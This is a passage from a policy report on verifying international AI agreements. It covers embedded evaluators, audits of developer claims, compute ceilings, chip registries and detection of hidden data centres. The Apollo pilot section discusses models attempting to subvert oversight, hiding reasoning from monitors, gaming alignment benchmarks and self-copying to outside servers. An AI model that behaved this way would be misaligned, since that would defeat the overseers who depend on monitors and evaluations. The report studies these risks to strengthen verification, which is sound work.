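### Other companies and the first reports

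Google and Meta have given METR considerable access without embedding any evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. xAI did not take part. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as examples of industry calls for embedded evaluators. But as of late November, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced teams like METR's at Anthropic.

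Neither embedded programme seems to have produced a report by then either. METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but these came out of an earlier project. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded evaluators, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reports are still the best guide to what deep access can produce.

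For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and other sensitive data, and interviewed researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR was still able to state its main conclusions about risk and to publish a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

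McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details would have shown competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable in this case, but a company could make it about almost any evidence of rapid progress. The older terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The October terms are narrower, and METR's first embedded report will show how much difference that makes.

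### Verifying or refuting a claim

An evaluator with six people and thousands of documents to review has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research proposes starting with a specific claim that the developer makes about its models. The evaluator then tries to verify or refute the claim, using whatever evidence that takes.

The OpenAI pilot has four claims:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
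- Strong evaluations do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

One clear case of attempted subversion in the company's logs would refute the claim about internal use. If the monitors find no such case, that supports the claim only as far as the monitors can be trusted, so the claim also depends on the claim about detectability. An evaluator can estimate how often the monitors catch subversion by planting known examples in the logs and counting how many get flagged, although a capable model might hide its reasoning better than it is hidden in the planted examples.

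This design is useful to a verifier because, like a safety case, it commits the developer to a statement that could turn out to be false. It also protects secrets, because the evaluator can review sensitive material and, in the version Apollo Research proposes, report only the conclusion. That could suit a treaty, whose members would want to know whether a company had crossed a red line without learning how it trains its models.

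The weakness of tying access to agreed claims is that the company helps choose what is tested. It can offer claims that it expects to pass, and the evaluator may never see evidence that would have suggested testing a different one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, since companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to game them.

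METR's other report of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from them were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, METR could not determine whether they had. A treaty body would have to record that as inconclusive, and the result would then depend on who carried the burden of proof.

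None of the four claims in Apollo's pilot states that a model lacks a dangerous capability. To use the pilot's method on a capability red line, a verifier would need the developer to make a specific claim, such as that no version of a model can copy itself to an outside server, even with the best known scaffold and no safeguards. That claim would determine most of the access the verifier needs, including a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to improve the scaffold.

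### How the arrangements measure up

The Forum's letter lists five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several people who run evaluation organisations, such as Transluce's chief executive, so the conditions partly reflect what evaluators want for themselves. They are still the most useful common standard available.

| Minimum condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
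|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control | Mostly. Anthropic has no veto, but it chose METR | Partly. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Partly. Only METR has the deepest access | Partly. Four organisations, none assigned to weapons risks |
| Open methods, terms and findings, with limited redaction | Mostly, on paper | Partly. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
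| Protection from retaliation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | Nearly. Model architecture is off limits | No |

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge, since thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. The largest problem for independence in both programmes is that the company selects its evaluators and can decline to invite them back, so an organisation that depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms even if it takes no money. The Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but Transluce's published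 list of terms includes neither.

OpenAI has fallen short of its pledge on access, as critics say. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a verifier would most want to know.

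OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The pilots could well lead to better access, and Apollo Research regards its own as a first step. But a list of approved witnesses seriously limits a verifier, because the employees most likely to report a violation may not be on it. Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. All three object to the new terms, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

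Anthropic's critics concentrate on numbers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. His objection depends on how common the problem is. If evaluators read a random fraction $f$ of the records and a violation left traces in $k$ of them, the chance that they miss every trace is roughly

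$$(1-f)^k.$$

A team that reads 2 per cent of the records will miss a violation that left 10 traces about 82 per cent of the time, and one that left 150 traces about 5 per cent of the time. Six people can therefore find widespread misconduct but could easily miss a single forbidden training run. Software that searches every record would help, as would employees who tell the team which ones to read. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was pleased that a company had volunteered for this kind of oversight at all.

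### What the law adds

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Several governments have begun to add outside checks, but none of the measures below seems to require auditors to test whether a model has crossed a specific capability red line.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to the embedded programmes. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its pilots to that pledge. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. OpenAI describes its own commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls, which an auditor could complete without testing for any prohibited capability.

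Two American states, Illinois and California, are going further. Illinois will require developers to have annual audits from 2028. How useful these are to a verifier depends on the standard auditors apply. If it is the developer's own safety framework, a company could pass by following a framework that has no red lines or that it recently relaxed. California's registry of auditors provides an official record of who is doing this work, which had been lacking, but it does not in itself give auditors the right to enter a company or see a model.

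In China, the state reviews many AI services before release, and developers cannot choose their examiner. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the cyberspace regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. The tests mainly concern a model's output, especially about politics. A 2024 technical standard also recommended that developers pay attention to self-replication and weapons, but its required tests did not cover them. The review does not cover models that a company uses only internally, which is the same gap that Apollo Research wants to close.

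The European Union has the strongest powers to inspect models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access may include source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

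However, the AI Office has no duty to use this power on any particular model. The Act's outright prohibitions cover practices, such as social scoring, rather than model capabilities. For the most capable models, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply, calls for outside evaluations with some exceptions. But it lets each developer define the level of risk it will accept, so an outside evaluator working under the code would test a model against the limit that its developer chose.

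## Computing power as a stand-in for capability, and finding undeclared chips

A treaty with a fixed limit on training compute would give every verifier the same number to check, whatever level of risk each developer had chosen to accept. If a developer trains a model on $N$ chips for a time $t$, and each chip can perform $F$ operations per second and uses a fraction $u$ of that capacity, the compute is

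$$C = N \times F \times u \times t.$$

If an Nvidia H100 performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and a training run uses 40 per cent of this, 1,000 H100s deliver $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second and reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The assumed usage is only 40 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

A verifier who knows only the number of chips and the time can still put an upper bound on the computation done, because $u$ cannot exceed 1. At this speed, 1,000 H100s need at least 11.6 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, however good the engineers are. Capability tests provide no such bound. The treaty also has to fix the numerical precision, since an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

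Negotiators would still have to choose the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under an international agreement. Four of them specify a limit: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

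| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limit on a group of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP | More than 16 H100s only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{19}$ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP per second |

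The strictest ban is a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. Their ceiling is below the compute used to train some models that are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about $5 \times 10^{24}$). The limit of 16 H100s matches the ceiling well because, on the assumptions above, that many chips would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost five years to reach the ceiling.

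### How fast a fixed ceiling loses its meaning

As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a compute ceiling has to fall over time to keep restricting that capability. Some estimates have the required compute falling by a factor of about 3 each year, others by a factor of about 6, and the highest by a factor of between 16 and 60.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Researchers can measure how much less compute it takes to predict text equally well, or how much less a later model needed to match an earlier one's test scores. The second measure also captures better data and whatever the later developer learned from the outputs of stronger models, so it tends to show compute requirements falling faster. It probably overstates how fast they fall for the first developer to reach a new capability, but it is the better guide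 once somebody has a dangerous model and others want to copy it.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the number of chips needed falls tenfold in

$$t_{10} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

The table shows what each rate would do to a ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Yearly saving | Two years on, the ceiling permits what once took | Time for the chips needed to fall tenfold |
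|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP | 0.6 years |

A treaty body that met every two years to lower the ceiling could keep up with the lowest rate. If the rate were 16-fold a year, the body would have to act more than once a year, which is faster than most treaties change. Scher and colleagues give no rate, but they expect models trained at their ceiling to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time such an agreement takes effect.

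They would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such limits, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations, declared chips or the spread of know-how. If a ban on research worked, it could keep the compute ceiling effective for considerably longer. But the verifier would have to judge what a researcher is thinking about and why, which is the kind of judgement that measuring compute was meant to avoid.

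More chips have a similar effect to better algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which both keep building data centres and compute doubles every six months. At the start, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7. A violation would then lead to harm sooner, so the other side would have to detect it and respond faster, which takes more monitoring. In this example, the agreement is worth keeping for both countries through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to month 31.8, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. The scenario is invented, and Gan does not offer the numbers as a forecast. But the mechanism seems sound, and it supports limiting chip production as well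 as training during a pause.

### Capability that a training ceiling does not count

All four ceilings apply to training, but a model can do more if its user lets it compute for longer on each problem. For example, on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness more than tripled between the low reasoning setting and the best one, without further training. A developer could keep a model just under the ceiling and make up some of the lost capability by using more computing power each time it runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that coordination may one day have to focus on running models, or on the training that follows the main run.

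Further training of a model that already works often takes little compute compared with the main training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP for it. To apply such a rule, a verifier needs to know which model a developer started from and how much compute others had already put into it.

Open-weight models make this harder. The best of them trail the leading closed models by a few months, so a capability that only one or two companies have today may soon be available to download. Someone who downloads the weights needs only enough chips to run or adjust the model, so there is no large training run to detect. The lag between countries may be about as short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A training ceiling can delay the next generation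 of models, but it doesn't restrict the use of weights that are already public.

Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a government that breaks a ban on large runs to do this, and warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. The verifier then has to add up the compute at every site that might be working on the same model. So far, decentralised runs have been much smaller than frontier runs. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful one reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and it used AI chips. The post also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, which nobody could recruit in secret.

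This is reassuring about phones but much less so about data centres. Developers have had little reason to spread out their training while they could legally do it in one place, so past runs are weak evidence of what is possible. A handful of medium-sized sites with good connections would also lose far less efficiency than thousands of home computers.

### Tracking chips from the factory

A verifier can add up compute only if it knows where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips rather than relying on finding the buildings where they are hidden, mainly because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and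 Micron) produce that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

In the tracking system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would record each chip when the factory makes it, then follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. A registry would hold its identity, owner and location. Governments would by default block transfers of chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside the system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient at present because, in the worst case, governments could halt the few plants that matter.

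They set aside the legal and commercial difficulties, which may be the larger part of the problem. The United States and China could not station inspectors at TSMC, ASML or Samsung through a treaty with each other, because those companies answer to other governments. China is also becoming less dependent on this supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a research group's summary of chip data, reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in the past year as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports to the country paused. A registry would therefore need the same access to Huawei's suppliers as to Nvidia's.

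After installation, the verifier has to know that a chip stays where it is. Scher and Thiergart discuss two ways to check. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and leave cameras behind. This could begin at once, but the host has to let them in. The other way is to have each chip, or a small processor beside it, answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after a round trip of $t$ seconds is at a distance of at most

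$$d_{\max} = \frac{ct}{2}.$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Network delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the connection is poor.

Such a check reveals roughly where the chip is without giving anyone access to the building, so many governments would prefer it to a visit. It depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that chips are secure enough yet to stop a state from doing this. The method also requires new chips or added hardware, so it does little to locate the millions of chips already in use.

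### How many existing chips have a known owner

Public information identifies the owners of most leading AI chips but the locations of few. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, but it searched only for large ones.

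Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips without following individual chips. It starts from the revenue that chip makers report and divides the sales among customers using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. The totals appear to be in H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100) rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI puts Google's capacity at around 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly a quarter of the world's total. A newer chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents.

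Koopmanschap and Barten argue that more work could identify the owners of much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But the data are too imprecise even for this rough bound. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the estimate of missing chips.

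A known buyer may also no longer have the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. An earlier working paper by Grunewald and Fist, released by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

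These quantities are large enough to matter under any of the proposed ceilings. Someone who could use 290,000 H100-equivalents in one training run would pass $10^{27}$ FLOP in about 100 days. In practice, the chips are probably scattered among many buyers. Fewer chips should also go missing under a treaty with a registry that tracks each one to its rack, since these smugglers were evading only export controls.

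Customs records can expose some of the losses. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China logged $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia logged only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't show where they are now.

Concentrated ownership helps a verifier more. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If all five declared their chips accurately, the registry would quickly cover most of the world's stock. But they rent much of their compute to others, so the registry would also have to record who was using the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford,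 concludes that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems plausible for declared chips.

### Looking for data centres that nobody declared

Searchers usually begin with documents. Building permits, company filings and the sales records of firms that supply cooling equipment or transformers can point to a site, as can a whistleblower. Analysts then examine satellite images, where they can usually tell a data centre from a warehouse by its cooling equipment.

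For example, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Google's Omaha site using satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of how much power the visible cooling equipment could support. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 237 megawatts (MW) and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses the chips, but labels this speculative because the outside of a building does not show who is using the computers inside.

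Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, each drawing roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

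The estimate that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones rests on one small open study. For it, Joshua Clymer built a classifier in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The real detection limit could be well below 10 MW, because the largest site that the classifier missed had about a third of that capacity. Four misses out of four are also compatible with a true detection rate of up to 53 per cent for small sites, by the same calculation that earlier gave an upper limit for a model that fails every attempt. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study sets no lower limit and that intelligence agencies may do better.

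The 10 MW figure may also be optimistic, because a classifier needs an image of the right place and a searcher must cover a whole country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. Epoch AI was searching in the United States, where planning records are fairly open and few owners try to hide their sites.

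A limit in megawatts also allows more compute every year, because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, about 2.7 times as much compute per megawatt as it has now. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records offer a partly independent check, because most buildings use less power at night while a data centre runs at a nearly constant load. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run at a nearly constant load, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and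 millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone are large enough to use that much power. The method needs the electricity company's cooperation and cannot detect a site that generates its own power.

The other methods are mostly useful for confirming a suspicion. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Instruments that detect vibration from pumps and fans can reveal an underground site if someone places them nearby. Intercepted communications help little because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

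### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

All these estimates assume that the owner has not tried to hide the site. If the owner has, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise warns that a well-hidden site with good security would be hard to find through inspections and supplier records.

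*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could secretly train a model on the seabed using 100,000 H100-equivalents. Cables could supply the 150 to 200 MW needed, and seawater would cool the chips, but maintenance would be difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and many common faults have to be fixed by hand. The operator of a seabed data center would have to install a lot of spare capacity and accept long delays.

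Construction would also be hard to hide. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, so few yards have experience with large pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry. Those sites are therefore the greater risk, but they have received less public study.

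How much a hidden site matters depends on the ceiling. The table again assumes H100 speed and 40 per cent utilisation, and does not account for the lower efficiency that concealment would probably cause.

| H100-equivalents | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{25}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
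| 1,000 | Poorly | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A developer could violate a ban at $10^{24}$ in a month, using a site that satellites would probably miss even without concealment, so the verifier would have to rely almost entirely on its registry. Violating a ban at $10^{27}$ would take a very large site, a very long time or many sites working together, each of which gives the verifier more chances to notice. The higher limit is much easier to enforce, but it lets developers legally train far stronger models.

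Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the day an agreement began, they would need to search for hidden ones only at the start. That would stop a concealed stock from growing, which is a good reason to begin the registry before anyone agrees on a ceiling. Better algorithms would still make the concealed chips more useful. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to produce a capability that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, then two years from now the same chips could produce it in 321 days. They would need 80 days if the yearly gain were 6 times, and 11 days if it were 16 times.

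## Checking what declared chips are used for

A registry shows where a chip is, but the same chip can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next. To enforce a ceiling on training, a verifier has to find out what work the chips have done, even though most owners will refuse to hand over their models and data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method that later schemes still borrow from. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model of 2022.)

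### Snapshots, training records and random inspections

During training, each chip holds a share of the model's weights in its memory and updates them after every step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, interrupts the work at random moments and copies those weights to the owner's storage. The moments are random because the owner could prepare for predictable ones. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that in practice only the same data would reproduce, and saves it where the owner cannot alter it.

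The developer separately keeps a training record, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the full weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors pick chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They check each serial number, look for damage from tampering, and collect the hashes. For every hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a record of the training that produced them.

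A developer could invent a record, so the verifier re-runs parts of it. It starts from one saved copy of the weights, $W_i$, repeats the next $k$ training steps with the recorded data, and compares the result, $W'_{i+k}$, with the copy the developer saved at that point. The record passes if

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon,$$

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and $\varepsilon$ allows for the small random differences that appear whenever anyone repeats a training run. Re-running 1 per cent of the record costs about 1 per cent of the original compute. If the record is genuine, the verifier learns how much compute the run took and what data went into it, and can test the finished model.

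Random inspection works well when a violation involves many chips. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips took part in a forbidden run and each kept evidence of it. Each chip that the inspectors pick has a 99 per cent chance of being innocent, so the chance that 300 picks all miss is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

The inspectors therefore have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used for prohibited work, according to the same formula that gave the limit for a model that fails every test. If only 100 chips were used this way, they would have to inspect about 3,000 for the same chance.

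Some chips used in a prohibited training run will hold no snapshot. Shavit's examples assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of chips would have at least one after 30 days, and the inspectors would need 314 picks instead of 300. A snapshot taken before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped the run at that point. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, a verifier would have to set the target at half the real limit.

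Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. This assumes a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP and 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises with the world's total computing capacity and falls as the limit rises. With today's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, the same formula gives about 160 inspectors at $10^{25}$ FLOP but 1,600 at $10^{24}$, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

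### What has to be true for the scheme to work

Shavit's scheme works only if the verifier knows about every chip and the chips' firmware keeps accurate logs. He concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's own security, so he relies on such attacks leaving damage that inspectors can see. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The scheme also depends on dangerous models still requiring long training runs on specialised chips.

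The firmware has to recognise which part of the memory holds weights, and whether the chip is training a model or doing something unrelated, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these apart. Until somebody found a way, he would exempt some chips from logging, and his guarantee would cover only the chips that were still logged.

The least secure assumption is that nobody can forge a training record. Other researchers had already fooled the re-running method when Shavit wrote. He adds that a forger knows the true record and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the forbidden run. Shavit did not solve this problem, but he suggested ways to make forgery harder. A developer could be required to start every run from weights produced by an agreed random-number generator, which would stop it from presenting one long run as several short ones.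 It could also submit a hash of its settings and training data before the run begins, when nobody yet knows what the snapshots will contain.

That last remedy does not suit reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during training. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023.

### Eight ways to check the work

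Shavit's scheme combines re-running with chips that log their own activity. Other proposals use the two methods separately or replace them with measurements from outside the chip.

| Method | What the verifier collects | What it can conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared work | Training records, saved weights, outputs | The declared work gives the claimed results | Works in research, but forgery is an open problem |
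| Measuring power | Electrical current or power | Use roughly fits the declaration | Trials on single chips |
| Tapping the network | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Traffic fits the declared work | Taps between servers are feasible, but the analysis is not |
| Limiting links | Wiring plans and connection speeds | Separate groups of chips cannot easily train together | Ordinary equipment may do, but wiring needs repeated checks |
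| Classifying workloads | Power readings or chip statistics | The chips are probably training, or probably not | Trials with mixed results against disguise |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Signed logs from the chip or a device beside it | Which programs, models and data the chip used | Basic features exist, but strong versions do not |
| Cameras and resident inspectors | Video, seals, visits | Nobody has moved or altered the chips | Available now |
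| Verified shutdown | Power readings, seals, video | The chips are not running | Physical checks are available, but built-in off-switches are a proposal |

Re-running also works for models in use, since a verifier can give the declared model a sample of past requests and check whether it produces roughly the same answers. But re-running confirms only what the owner declared. To find undeclared work, the verifier has to estimate the total work the chips did and subtract the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, calls this compute accounting.

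The subtraction is imprecise, and at a large site even a small percentage error can hide many chips. If a verifier can account for the work of 100,000 H100s only to within 5 per cent, the equivalent of 5,000 chips could be doing other work undetected. On the previous section's assumptions, those chips would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in six days but would need 16 years to reach $10^{27}$. Compute accounting is therefore a reasonable way to check a high compute ceiling but a poor way to check a low one.

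### The power trials of 2026

Power draw is useful because a verifier can measure it without trusting the chip. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive an upper limit on how much hidden computation could be taking place at a given power reading. The limit is much tighter when the verifier can re-run the declared work and knows how much power that work needs.

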